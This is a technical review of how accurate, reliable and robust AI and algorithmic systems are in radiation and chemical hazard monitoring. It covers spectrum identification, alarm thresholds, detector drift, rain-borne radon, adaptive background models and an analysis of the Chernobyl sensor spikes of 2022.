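# Reliability, robustness and input-data accuracy of AI systems used in hazard monitoring and emergency response

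## From sensor reading to emergency decision

Emergency planners group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards together because a release of any of them can harm many people before anyone notices it. Chemical hazards include industrial gases such as chlorine as well as chemical weapons, and biological hazards are disease-causing organisms and the toxins they make. Radiological hazards come from radioactive material, such as a missing medical or industrial source, while nuclear hazards involve uranium, plutonium and the chain reactions they can sustain. Border agencies, fire services and health authorities monitor all of these with automatic instruments and increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret the readings. A missed release leaves people exposed, while a false alarm can close a port or empty a railway station.

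The *EU CBRNe Glossary* (Goulart De Medeiros, Lequarre and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as finding a hazard and in some cases assessing its type. Some instruments identify a hazard more specifically than others. Radiation spectrometers, which come as hand-held identifiers, backpacks and drive-through portals, sort the photons from radioactive material by energy. The simplest chemical sensors are glass tubes whose contents change colour when exposed to a particular gas, while infrared and Raman spectrometers identify a chemical by how it absorbs or scatters light. Detectors for airborne biological hazards draw in air and screen the particles, usually by size and fluorescence, and a laboratory test then has to establish what the particles are. Models of spread combine the source term (the substance, its amount, and the time and height of the release) with the weather to calculate where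 the material will go. Assistants for responders range from reference software to chatbots built on language models. One example of reference software is TRACE, a phone app the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides to help customs officers assess radiation alarms.

Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, is used unevenly across these tools. *Benchmarking Algorithm for RadioNuclide Identification (BARNI) Literature Review* (Monterial, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reported that most commercial hand-held radiation identifiers still ran hard-coded decision trees that imitated an expert's reasoning. *FSA Isotope ID*, a Sandia National Laboratories program for the identifiers that first responders carry or mount on vehicles, fits each measurement with combinations of stored reference signals, or templates. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope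 identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) attributes the limited use of large neural networks in gamma-ray work to a shortage of labelled measurements. Hand-held chemical identifiers rely mostly on stored libraries. Most operational models of spread solve physical equations, while neural networks serve as faster substitutes in research. Some biological detectors apply fixed limits to particle fluorescence, and others use a trained classifier. Radiation detection has the best public test data, and a single gamma-ray reading is enough to show the whole path from sensor to decision. A chemical or biological alarm follows the same steps, but the error rates for radiation do not apply to it.

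### A caesium peak on its background

Suppose a lorry carrying an industrial gauge that contains caesium-137 passes a detector at a border crossing. Caesium-137 gives off photons with an energy of 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). In a common type of detector, each photon that interacts with a sodium iodide crystal produces a flash of light. Electronics convert the brightness of the flash into a channel number, and the energy calibration links channels to photon energies. The photon counts in all the channels make up the spectrum.

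Photons that deposit all their energy in the crystal form a peak at 662 keV. Others scatter back out after depositing only part of it, forming a broad shelf at lower energies. The peak has some width because the crystal's response varies even between photons of the same energy. Phan, Bobin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification*, simulated a typical sodium iodide detector with a resolution of 6.5 per cent at this energy, which makes the caesium peak about 43 keV wide at half its height.

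Background is the signal that the detector records when no hazard is present. It comes from cosmic rays and from natural potassium, uranium and thorium in soil, concrete and stone. The IAEA's guidance on assessing radiation alarms, *Expert Support in the Assessment of Alarms and Alerts*, gives an environmental dose rate of 0.03 to 0.3 microsieverts per hour, with high values common in cities built with granite. (These figures are from the draft; the IAEA published the final text in December 2025.) An instrument that only counts photons cannot distinguish a granite monument from a weak source. This is why Mitchell and Harding, in *GADRAS Isotope ID User's Manual for Analysis of Gamma-Ray Measurements*, argue that algorithms using the whole spectrum can be substantially more sensitive than those using only the count rate.

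For a clear peak, the IAEA recommends adding up the counts in the peak's channels and subtracting the counts in an equal number of neighbouring channels. If the caesium channels hold 500 counts and the neighbours 400, the excess is 100. Radioactive decay is random, so a count of N scatters by roughly √N, and the uncertainty on the difference is √(500 + 400) = 30. An excess of more than three times its uncertainty is unlikely to be due to chance. If the lorry passes in a tenth of the time, the counts fall to 50 and 40 and the excess to 10, but the uncertainty falls only to 9.5. The excess from the same source is now about as large as its uncertainty, so it could easily be due to chance. Mobile instruments typically work with intervals of one to four seconds, which is why the IAEA prefers to measure for several minutes when the object is standing still.

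Sensor readings can also contain errors that no calculation on a single spectrum will remove. Electrical faults and nearby radio transmitters can create false counts. Rain washes natural radon decay products out of the air and temporarily raises the background, and drift slowly moves the peak away from its proper channel.

Many sites rely on an officer to send sensor data to specialists elsewhere, and the IAEA warns of considerable delays when they do. Automatic transfer is faster but produces far more data: ten detectors that each record a spectrum every two seconds generate 432,000 spectra a day. Forwarding only the readings that set off the local alarm reduces the volume, but specialists can then no longer find anything the local instrument missed. They also need the background from before and after the alarm, because without it a sound measurement can be impossible to interpret.

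### From counts to a name

Monterial and colleagues divide identification methods into two families. Peak search and match locates the peaks, reduces each to an energy and an area, and looks these up in a library of known emissions; a peak near 662 keV points to caesium-137. Template matching compares the entire spectrum, shelf included, with stored signatures. Phan and colleagues write the model behind their version as

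y ~ Poisson(Xa)

Here y is the list of counts in every channel. Each column of the table X holds the normalised signature of one radionuclide (a radioactive isotope), with one more column for the background, and a lists how many counts each column contributes. The program searches for the non-negative values of a that make the observed counts most probable. On its own, this search tends to fit random noise with small amounts of radionuclides that are not present. The program therefore adds radionuclides one at a time and stops when a statistical test shows no real improvement in the fit. If caesium-137 is among those added, the program displays its name.

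A neural network learns from labelled spectra instead of using an explicit equation of this sort, and it gives each radionuclide a score between 0 and 1. Phan and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated spectra containing up to four of nine radionuclides, with every signature known exactly. The template fit made at least one mistake in 2.8 per cent of spectra, against 4.5 per cent for a network that scored all nine at once. Most of the difference came from spectra with few counts, where the template fit benefits from having the statistics of decay built in.

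Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, trained models on about 1,600 spectra measured in the laboratory with high-resolution germanium detectors and tested them on 123 newer ones. Their best model was right in 92 per cent of the identifications it reported, compared with 68 per cent for a standard commercial program. The commercial program missed fewer radionuclides, finding 97 per cent of those present against the model's 92. Cadmium-109 illustrates how the commercial program's extra false identifications arise. Its one useful photon, at 88 keV, is close in energy to an X-ray from lead. The commercial program found every cadmium sample, but more than half of its cadmium reports were wrong. The trained model also took account of the other peaks in the spectrum.

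The two results are compatible because the studies compared their methods with different alternatives. Emmons and colleagues' method outperformed a peak-matching program, using peaks that human analysts had already fitted carefully. Phan and colleagues tested a neural network against a full statistical fit, on simulated data that met the fit's assumptions. Neither result shows that machine learning in general is better or worse at identifying a source.

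### The alarm and what follows it

Someone must set the threshold above which an excess triggers an alarm. Raising it reduces false positives, which are alarms or identifications for something that is not there, but increases false negatives, which are misses. The IAEA calls the usual starting point the critical limit. With 400 background counts expected in both sets of channels, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √800, or about 28, from chance alone. Accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false positive puts the threshold at 1.645 × 28, or roughly 47 counts. The lorry's excess of 100 is well above this. In the shorter measurement the threshold is 15 and the excess only 10, so the result is a false negative. To detect a source 95 per cent of the time in the longer measurement, the average excess must be about 96 counts, roughly twice the threshold.

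A 5 per cent risk of a false alarm is also far too high in practice, because a detector that tests a spectrum every two seconds would raise about 90 false alarms an hour. Operators need much stricter settings, but these make the detector miss more real hazards, and the problem is worse where such hazards are rare.

*Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback on RADAI, a set of simulated hour-long drives through city streets. It compared a neural network with a template-based method by counting the sources that each both detected and correctly identified.

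| Permitted false alarms | Neural network | Template-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one per hour | 29.5% | 26.3% |
| Fewer than one per four hours | 17.4% | 22.3% |
| Fewer than one per eight hours | 13.9% | 20.3% |

The figures are low because the test is hard. RADAI uses source strengths chosen so that standard algorithms would detect the sources only about half the time. The reversal in ranking matters more, because a buyer who saw only the first row would choose the network, which would be the wrong choice if they could tolerate only one false alarm per shift. For industrial sources, which include caesium-137, the template-based method was well ahead even at the loosest setting, with 58 per cent against the network's 39.

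The next step after an alarm is confirmation, usually by repeating the measurement with the same instrument or a better one. If the excess does not return, the IAEA regards a false alarm as likely. This inference depends on the quality of the repeat measurement, since a hurried one can miss a weak source by chance. The instrument may also fail to identify the source. Matos (2025), in *Remote Sensing IAEA Activities*, shows commercial identifiers returning "unknown" or several candidates at once.

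Even a perfect measurement does not determine the right response. The IAEA distinguishes false alarms, which are not caused by radioactive material, from innocent alarms, which are caused by legal or exempt material such as a patient's medical isotope or a cargo of ceramic tiles. Only a non-innocent alarm involves material outside regulatory control. The lorry's gauge gives the same spectrum whether or not its owner has a licence, so the officer and the specialist have to check the transport papers alongside the spectrum before they release or detain the vehicle. An error at this last step can undo correct work at all the earlier ones. The guidance recommends AI for sorting alarms, using a trained classifier to separate ordinary background and natural radioactivity from alarms that a specialist should examine. Specialists still validate the results, and the guidance does not expect AI to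 replace them.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and stated confidence

Suppliers often use three words interchangeably for different properties of such a system. One is accuracy, which means being right on average. High accuracy can make a poor program look good. In the spectra simulated by Phan and colleagues, for example, each radionuclide was present only about a fifth of the time, so a program that always answered "absent" would have scored about 80 per cent.

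Reliability means being right consistently, over time and across conditions. Phan and colleagues set both of their methods, a template fit and a network, to name an absent radionuclide in about 1 per cent of spectra. Both came close to that rate over the whole test set. But when they broke the results down by total counts and by the number of radionuclides present, only the template fit stayed near 1 per cent, a difference hidden by the overall average.

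Robustness means being right when the inputs are degraded, and the ranking of the two methods changed under that test. The researchers distorted the spectra slightly, as material around a source does, without updating either method. The template fit then named an absent radionuclide in 12.2 per cent of spectra and the network in 4.5 per cent. The fit had added radionuclides to account for the distortion, whereas the network relied mainly on the positions of the peaks. When the researchers built the distortion into the template model and retrained the network on it, the fit again did better. A contribution to an IAEA technical meeting, *Deep Learning-Based Approach for Real-Time Radioisotope Identification*, calls simple library matching "highly inadequate" for mixed isotopes and for calibration drift. The results from Phan and colleagues support the criticism about changed conditions, but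 not a general criticism about mixtures, which a full statistical fit handled better than the network did.

One more property concerns the number that a classifier prints beside the name. Confidence calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right: of all the readings marked "caesium-137, 90 per cent", nine in ten should be caesium-137. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a model's answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

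ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Band k contains nₖ of the N answers, aₖ is the share of them that are right, and cₖ is their average stated confidence. An invented set of 100 identifications shows the calculation.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09, an average gap of nine percentage points. Comparing overall averages gives a gap of only five points (81 per cent average confidence, 76 per cent correct), because the model's underconfidence in the lowest band partly cancels its overconfidence in the other two.

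Poor calibration need not harm the alarm itself. Bachleda and colleagues set their threshold by moving a cut-off along the network's scores until the false alarms fell below the limit, which only requires the scores to rank readings in the right order. Poor calibration matters when a person reads the score as a probability and uses it to decide whether to take a second measurement, which needs ten minutes. A low ECE does not guarantee that the scores are useful. A model that attached 76 per cent to every one of the hundred answers above would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help the officer tell the good answers from the bad. The ECE also describes only readings like those in the test. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data met in use, can make a well-calibrated model overconfident even if the model itself has not changed.

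## Drifting sensors and changing backgrounds

Distribution shift can occur even when every part of a monitoring system is working. The readings can stop resembling the model's training data because a detector warms up in the sun, rain brings natural radioactivity to the ground, or a gas sensor ages by a few months. This shift is rarely detectable from a single reading.

### Gain drift and saturation

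The gain of a radiation detector is the factor that converts the light from each photon into a channel number. If the gain rises by 5 per cent and the energy calibration stays the same, a 662 keV photon registers at about 695 keV (662 × 1.05). The shift is proportional to energy, so the potassium-40 peak at 1,460 keV moves by 73 keV and a peak at 60 keV moves by 3 keV.

A 5 per cent shift is enough to make the program miss the source in the lorry at the border crossing. The caesium peak is about 43 keV wide and has moved by 33 keV. Suppose the peak is bell-shaped and the program counts photons in a band of that width centred on 662 keV. The share of the peak inside the band then falls from 76 per cent to 26. The excess falls from 100 counts to about 34, below the alarm threshold of 47. Much of the displaced peak also lands in the neighbouring channels, which the program subtracts as background.

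In *Automatic calibration of gamma-ray detectors deployed in uncontrolled environments*, Salathe, Abgrall and colleagues (2026) report that temperature is the main cause of gain drift in sodium iodide detectors. They ran one outdoors for a week in which the air temperature varied between about 10 and 35 °C, and its gain varied over a range of roughly 3.5 per cent, which would move the caesium peak by 23 keV. A standard temperature correction would not have helped, because this detector's gain fell as the air warmed, while the gain of another detector of the same model rose with temperature in a test chamber. Warmth reduces the crystal's light output, but it can also let the electronics collect more of that light and make the photomultiplier (the tube that turns the light into an electrical pulse) amplify more strongly. The balance between these effects differs from one unit to the next.

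The response is also not quite linear. Salathe and colleagues describe it as

C = gL / (1 + kL) + o

where C is the channel number, L the light from the crystal, g the gain, o a small electronic offset and k the saturation of the photomultiplier, which responds less than proportionally to bright flashes. With k at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the middle of the range they simulated, a caesium photon registers about 1.3 per cent too low and a 2,614 keV photon from thorium about 5 per cent too low. Multiplying the whole scale by one factor cannot put both peaks in their proper places.

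In a strong radiation field, photons can arrive faster than a detector can count them. A detector needs a few microseconds to recover after each photon, and a photon that arrives in this dead time either goes uncounted or merges with the one before it into a single pulse of higher energy. In some detectors every such arrival also prolongs the dead time, so the recorded rate can fall as the field gets stronger. The recorded rate is then n × e^(−nτ), where n is the true rate and τ the dead time. With τ at 5 microseconds, 10,000 photons per second give a recorded rate of about 9,500, but a million per second give only about 6,700. Bandstra, Abgrall and colleagues (2023), in *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors*, leave such effects out of their background models because dead time normally takes up no more than about 1 per cent of their detectors' running time,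 an assumption that fails close to a strong source.

### Rain and radon

Rain raises background radiation. Uranium in soil and rock produces radon-222, a gas with a half-life of 3.8 days, and some of it rises to cloud height before it decays. Raindrops carry its decay products, lead-214 and bismuth-214, to the ground. Their half-lives are 27 and 20 minutes, so the extra radiation outlasts the rain. *Characterization of precipitation-induced radon progeny deposition events using a city-scale sensor network* (Das, Abgrall and colleagues, 2025) found that most such episodes in Chicago lasted between two and five hours, including the decay afterwards.

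Rainfall predicts the size of the rise only moderately well. At one Chicago street corner, a measure based on rainfall accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in peak radon signal between episodes. Much of the rest probably depends on where the air has been, since land releases far more radon than the sea. One December episode produced much more radiation than its rainfall implied, and Das and colleagues suspect that the air had crossed a uranium-rich part of Wyoming. On calm, dry nights, a layer of warmer air can also trap radon near the ground, sometimes raising background radiation as much as rain does.

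Bandstra, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025), in *Full Spectrum Modeling of In Situ Gamma-ray Detector Measurements*, modelled 28 of these episodes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and call them a common source of false alarms for traditional algorithms. Radon is harder to recognise at stations that record only a dose rate, because they have no spectrum. For one such station in Bilbao, Alegría, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues (2024), in *Gamma Dose Rate Measurements in Northern Spain*, found that rainfall correlated more closely with the day's high readings, which are the ones that trigger alarms, than with its average.

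The effects of rain and gain drift can also combine. A 5 per cent gain error moves bismuth-214's strong 609 keV peak to 639 keV, only about half a peak width from the caesium-137 peak.

### Ageing, poisoning and humidity in gas sensors

Many chemical sensors consist of a metal-oxide layer on a heater that keeps it at several hundred degrees. Oxygen from the air settles on the hot surface and binds electrons, which raises the layer's electrical resistance. In the common tin dioxide type, a gas such as carbon monoxide reacts with that oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance drops.

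Each part of this process changes with time and weather. *Metal oxide semiconducting nanomaterials for air quality gas sensors* attributes drift mainly to oxygen slowly diffusing from the surface into the oxide, and notes that the material's grains can also grow with use. Poisoning happens when a gas leaves reaction products on the surface, so a sensor's response can depend on gases it was exposed to months earlier. Humidity acts within minutes. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensors* explains that water reacts with the surface oxygen and lowers the baseline resistance, takes up sites oxygen would otherwise occupy, and hinders the target gas from reaching the surface. The drop in resistance resembles the response to a gas, while the other two effects weaken the response to a real one. Damp air can therefore make both false alarms and missed detections more likely. Filters can protect against moisture,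 but *A Novel Miniature and Selective CMOS Gas Sensor for Gas Mixture Analysis* notes that they add to the cost. The temperature of the surrounding air also affects the sensor, despite its heater.

Drift proper is slower, occurring over months or longer according to *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, because manufacturers usually age the sensors artificially before sale to remove the early changes. The paper also describes drift as systematic, so software can in principle correct it.

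That correction is harder for gas sensors than for radiation detectors. A gamma-ray detector always has potassium-40 around it, which emits gamma rays at a fixed energy that can serve as a reference. Clean air gives a gas sensor a baseline but no comparable reference signal, and a steady baseline does not show how strongly the sensor would still respond to chlorine. Checking that requires exposing the sensor to a known gas.

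### A classifier tested on drifted spectra

One way to cope with gain drift is to give the classifier features that change little when the peaks move. Abdolpour, Masoudi and Fathi (2026), in *Comparison of nonlinear autoencoder and linear PCA dimensionality reduction*, tested two ways to produce such features. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the 1,024 channel counts with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between spectra as possible. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress each spectrum into a few numbers and rebuild the spectrum from them, and it can also use relationships that weighted sums cannot express. The researchers reduced each spectrum to 16 numbers by each method and passed them to the same small classifier. They trained on simulated spectra containing one to six radionuclides.

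They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported radionuclides that are present) with recall R (the share of those present that the classifier reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On real laboratory spectra, the PCA version had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.95, for an F1 score of 0.91. F1 is weighted towards the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot achieve a high F1 score by reporting everything.

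| Input to the classifier | F1, simulated spectra with 20% gain drift | F1, real spectra |
|---|---|---|
| 16 autoencoder features | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16 PCA features | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| All 1,024 channels | 0.68 | 0.91 |

On simulated spectra without drift, the autoencoder and PCA features both scored 0.98 to 0.99. The autoencoder's advantage therefore appears only when conditions change, and a test on well-calibrated data would not have revealed it. Keeping more PCA features did not close the gap, since 114 of them scored 0.72 under drift.

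Even the better score is poor, because a recall of 0.82 leaves nearly one radionuclide in five unreported. However, the test was severe. A drift of 20 per cent moves the caesium peak to 794 or 530 keV and is more than five times the range that Salathe and colleagues recorded in their week outdoors.

The comparison leaves out several things a buyer would want to know. Abdolpour and colleagues stretched or compressed the energy scale uniformly, whereas real drift is not quite linear. They added drift only to the test spectra, so the study does not show whether training on drifted spectra or recalibrating first would have removed the difference. The study used 90 real spectra, which covered four of the six radionuclides. Every mixture in the study contained at least one radionuclide, and F1 does not count correct reports that a radionuclide is absent, so the scores do not measure the false-alarm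 rate during hours of ordinary background.

### Automatic recalibration

Correcting the energy scale before the classifier receives the spectrum deals with the cause. Holding the detector at a constant temperature would keep the scale stable but takes a lot of power. A common software method, peak locking, adjusts the gain to keep one or two natural peaks in place. It corrects the whole scale by a single factor, which leaves errors at low energies. It also fails if a peak drifts out of the software's search range.

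In the Oak Ridge work, Bandstra and colleagues first recalibrated the gain every ten minutes using the potassium-40 peak. In heavy rain this could go badly wrong, probably because strong bismuth-214 lines nearby distorted the peak. They then added a second step for each minute of data, which tried 100 gains within 2 per cent of the current one and used the results to find the gain that best fitted the whole spectrum.

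Salathe and colleagues built a continuous version of this idea for unattended detectors. Their software models the background as six components: potassium, uranium, thorium, radon decay products and two produced by cosmic rays. It blurs the components' spectra to match the detector's resolution and places them on the detector's channel scale using trial values of the gain, saturation and offset. It finds the amount of each component that best reproduces the measured counts, then changes the trial values and repeats until it can reduce the mismatch no further. In the chamber test, it did this once a minute on the latest four minutes of data. Because radon has its own component, rain mostly changes the fitted amounts rather than the gain.

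In the chamber, at temperatures from −25 to +50 °C, the peaks at 122 and 1,460 keV stayed within 1 per cent of their correct positions. During the week outdoors, which included rain, the potassium peak stayed within 0.25 per cent. At the caesium peak, a 1 per cent error would be about 7 keV and a 0.25 per cent error less than 2 keV, compared with the 33 keV error that hid the lorry's source. The peaks also grew wider in the cold, which recalibration cannot correct because it moves a peak without sharpening it. The results come from a single type of detector.

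An unexpected source near the detector could skew the fit, since none of the six components describes it. The software therefore stops updating the calibration when the mismatch exceeds a set limit and keeps the last good one until the fit recovers. This prevents the source from distorting the energy scale, but leaves any drift uncorrected while a strong source remains.

### Models that update during use

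A well-calibrated detector still needs a model of the background where it stands. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) learns one from measurements:

X ≈ AV

Each row of X is a measured spectrum, V holds a few component spectra, and A lists how much of each component every measurement contains. No entry may be negative, as befits photon counts, which only ever add up. To test a new spectrum, the program fits it once with the background components alone and once with a source template added, and calculates

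ℓ = 2(L_background − L_background+source)

where each L measures how badly the fit describes the counts. A large ℓ means that the source explains something the background cannot. In one example from Jones, Bandstra and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification*, a spectrum containing caesium-137 scored 36.8 against an alarm threshold of 21.6.

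If the surroundings have changed since training, the background model fits poorly, and adding a source template can improve the fit even when no source is present. Jones and colleagues therefore refit the background model every ten minutes on the most recent hour of spectra that raised no alarm. They trained a fixed and an adaptive version on data from Washington, D.C., and ran both on data from rural New Mexico. The fixed version raised many false alarms. The adaptive version also did poorly at first but improved after its first refit. It also raised far fewer alarms than the fixed version at a stationary detector on a rainy day. A ten-minute cycle is too slow when a detector starts moving after a long stop, so the program keeps earlier, more complex background models in memory and switches to one when it fits better.

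Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, propose a system for electronic noses that adjusts itself after every sample. An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors whose combined pattern identifies a smell. The system's first network, whose units exchange brief pulses, adjusts the strength of its connections based on the timing of those pulses, without needing labels. Its output enters a reservoir, a network with fixed internal connections that separates similar patterns. Within the reservoir, only the output layer learns. The system picks the gas with the highest score and uses that answer as the label for its next adjustment.

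The main test simulated 36 sensors and five gases over 50 stages, with labelled data for the first ten. Drift was gradual, random or abrupt, or took the form of failing sensors. The full system identified the gases more accurately than versions without the first network or without continued learning, and more accurately than an enlarged reservoir with the same total number of neurons. It also outperformed older methods on real recordings of six gases made over 36 months, but that comparison used only the gas on which each method did best, and emergency responders would need the result for the worst.

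### When a hazard rises slowly

A model that keeps learning may start to treat a hazard as background. A leaking container or settling contamination can raise radiation readings over hours, much as rain does. The 2023 method of Bandstra and colleagues is vulnerable to this error because it assumes that slow rises in count rate come from radon and fast ones from sources. That assumption is reasonable at a road junction, where most sources pass in vehicles, but it can be wrong for a leak.

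Their method excludes readings well above or below the running average from that average, even if they trigger no alarm. It also checks separately for signs of radon when there is no rain. A rain sensor can supply further evidence, but at one Chicago site it registered rain for hours without any rise in counts, and later recorded little rain while the counts rose, perhaps because its pole sheltered it. The researchers therefore classify a period as rain if either the count rate or the rain sensor indicates it. This means the sensor cannot rule out rain as the explanation when counts rise slowly in dry weather.

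To avoid needless retraining, the system also retrains its background model only when the fit gets worse. But a new source can worsen the fit too. If the first retraining does not help, the system retrains with an extra component, and a person may need to investigate only if that also fails. Either retraining could therefore add the source to the background model before anyone investigates.

Jones and colleagues warn that a source too weak to raise an alarm can enter the training data and make similar sources harder to detect later. Their method excludes the seconds before and after each alarm, working outwards until the combined signal falls below a lower threshold. This removes the faint beginning and end of an encounter, but it does not exclude sources that never raise an alarm. They decided against excluding every reading above a second, lower threshold because this could also discard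 genuine variation that the model needs. The method remains weak at handling sources that resemble natural background. In field tests, most encounters with radium-226 ended up in the training data, which made radium even harder to detect. Those tests used vehicles driving past sources, so they do not show how the method handles a source that builds up over hours.

The recalibration software of Salathe and colleagues takes its components from physics simulations and can change only their amounts. This prevents it from learning a caesium peak as a new kind of background, but also makes it less able to adapt to surroundings that the simulations did not cover.

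The gas-sensor system has no fixed reference of this kind. It labels each sample as one of the gases it was trained on and then learns from that label, so a mistake can reinforce itself. The simulated test contained only the five gases from the training stages, so its results do not show what would happen if an unfamiliar gas slowly appeared. Recalibrating with known gases would provide an outside check, and Dong and colleagues accept that it restores performance reliably, but they designed their method for places where nobody can supply those gases regularly.

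## False readings from monitoring networks

Drift and rain change what a detector records, but a correct measurement can also be altered before it reaches the people who need it. Fixed monitoring networks send readings from many unattended detectors to a central computer, which passes them to regulators, public maps and forecasting models. In the best-documented case, readings from Chernobyl at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine probably did not match the radiation on the ground.

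### The Chernobyl spikes of February 2022

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the contaminated exclusion zone around it on 24 February 2022. The zone's early-warning network had 66 working gamma detectors, which measured the dose rate and sent it by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl. On that day and the next, 39 of them reported sudden rises, according to *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (Wood, Beresford and colleagues, 2023), which took the readings from a website that had copied them.

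The largest relative rise was at Ladyzychi, about 30 km south-east of the plant, where the dose rate reached 576 times its baseline, an increase of 60 microsieverts per hour. Readings from some detectors at the plant rose by 62 to 90 microsieverts per hour, but their baselines were much higher, so this was only 12 to 38 times the normal level. Thirty detectors stopped reporting immediately after their readings spiked. Readings from the other nine returned to baseline within three hours, and then those detectors also stopped reporting. By 2 March, 55 of the network's detectors were reporting again, all with normal readings.

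On the morning of 25 February, Ukraine's nuclear regulator said that specialists at the laboratory running the network linked the readings to heavy military vehicles disturbing the topsoil, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Excess radiation in Chornobyl zone*. The Polish government's version on Gov.pl (2022) called this only the "presumptive cause", and the IAEA's *Update 1* (2022) also said that vehicles may have been responsible. That caution soon disappeared, and the BBC's *Chernobyl* stated the regulator's explanation as fact. It also quoted a nuclear materials expert who expected the levels to fall over the next couple of days. In late April, the IAEA's director general still attributed the rises to heavy equipment, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Radiation level at Chornobyl NPP normal*.

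French specialists were more careful. In *Situation of nuclear facilities in Ukraine* (2022), IRSN, the country's radiation protection institute, could neither confirm nor refute the explanation and advised caution about the measurements. The independent laboratory CRIIRAD said the situation was "extremely worrying" if the values were real, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Ukraine reports higher Chernobyl radiation after Russians capture plant* (2022).

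The IAEA judged the readings harmless because the regulator had given it a maximum of 9.46 microsieverts per hour. The network's public map showed values ten times higher. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* that two detectors had reached 93 microsieverts per hour that morning, hours before the IAEA's statement. A Finnish radiation official told Zetter that levels above 100 microsieverts per hour for more than 48 hours would normally lead to an evacuation.

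### Could vehicles have caused the rise?

Wood and colleagues tested the soil explanation by calculating the largest rise that disturbed soil could produce. Most of the gamma radiation in the zone comes from caesium-137 in the top few centimetres of ground. They divided the soil around a detector into rings, out to a distance of 50 metres, and into layers one centimetre thick, down to a depth of 10 centimetres. Leaving aside a small loss in the air, each piece contributes in proportion to

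a × 2πr × e^(−μs) / d²

where a is the caesium concentration in the layer, r the radius of the ring, d the distance to the detector and s the length of soil that the photons must cross. The absorption rate μ is 0.08 per centimetre. Photons from distant soil reach a detector one metre above the ground at a shallow angle, so even a thin covering absorbs many of them. From a depth of one centimetre, 92 per cent escape if the detector is directly overhead, but only about 45 per cent if it is ten metres away.

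The researchers then supposed that vehicles had lifted the top three centimetres of soil across the circle and that all of it had stayed in the lowest two metres of air for an hour. This would create a cloud of about 380 tonnes of soil around a single detector, far denser than a severe dust storm. They also assumed that the floating soil absorbed no photons. Even so, the dose rate rose to only 2.2 times the baseline, or 3 times if the detector stood on a concrete base that had blocked the radiation from directly below. When they let the floating soil absorb photons, the rise disappeared. The possible rise is small because vehicles can only uncover caesium that is already in the ground. The reading at Ladyzychi was nearly 200 times higher than this upper limit.

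The calculation covers only the soil around each detector, and dust from a more contaminated place could in principle exceed the limit. But caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so enough dust to raise a reading hundreds of times would have settled nearby and kept the dose rate high. The detectors that came back days later showed no such effect. The security researcher Ruben Santamarta notes in Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?* (2024) that the same network reported no spikes during the forest fires of 2020, whose smoke carried caesium as far as Kyiv. Santamarta also points to footage of damp, partly snowy roads on the day of the invasion, whereas Wood and colleagues had assumed fairly dry ground because weather records showed no rain or snow since 20 February. If the ground was damp, the soil explanation is weaker still.

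Ukraine's nuclear regulator later led a ground survey, which Balashevska and colleagues described in the *Journal of Radiological Protection* in 2023. According to Santamarta's summary in Reversemode, *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'*, the team measured radiation where detectors had spiked and found levels much the same as before the invasion. The summary also reports that the team called the soil explanation, which the regulator itself had first given, "barely plausible". Babel reported that specialists also found no contamination in two formerly occupied communities in the Kyiv region, but they were looking for radioactive material carried out of the zone, so their result is weak evidence about the detectors. A survey made months after the spikes could have missed a gas that had blown away, but it should have found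 fresh caesium.

### Leak, interference or fabrication

A leak from the plant fits the readings no better. It would have raised the dose rate near the plant first and then downwind. The two largest relative rises were about 30 km from the plant in opposite directions, at Ladyzychi and near the Belarusian border to the north-west. The same wind could not have carried a cloud to both places, and at wind speeds of at most 6.4 km per hour, the cloud would have needed nearly five hours to reach either one.

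Wood and colleagues doubt that military radar or jamming equipment disturbed the detectors' electronics, because some detectors spiked while their neighbours did not, and because they see no reason for much military activity at Ladyzychi, which lies on a minor road. Other Ukrainian networks in areas of fighting also showed nothing similar. Wood and colleagues find it more plausible that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals, a disruption that need not produce any geographical pattern.

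The evidence for disrupted reception is weak. It rests partly on the town of Slavutych, where a detector connected by cable showed no rise. Elsewhere, 27 detectors never reported a spike, but all of them had stopped reporting before the highest readings on the morning of 25 February, so spikes there might have gone unrecorded. Wood and colleagues also do not demonstrate how a disrupted signal would produce a believable dose rate rather than no reading.

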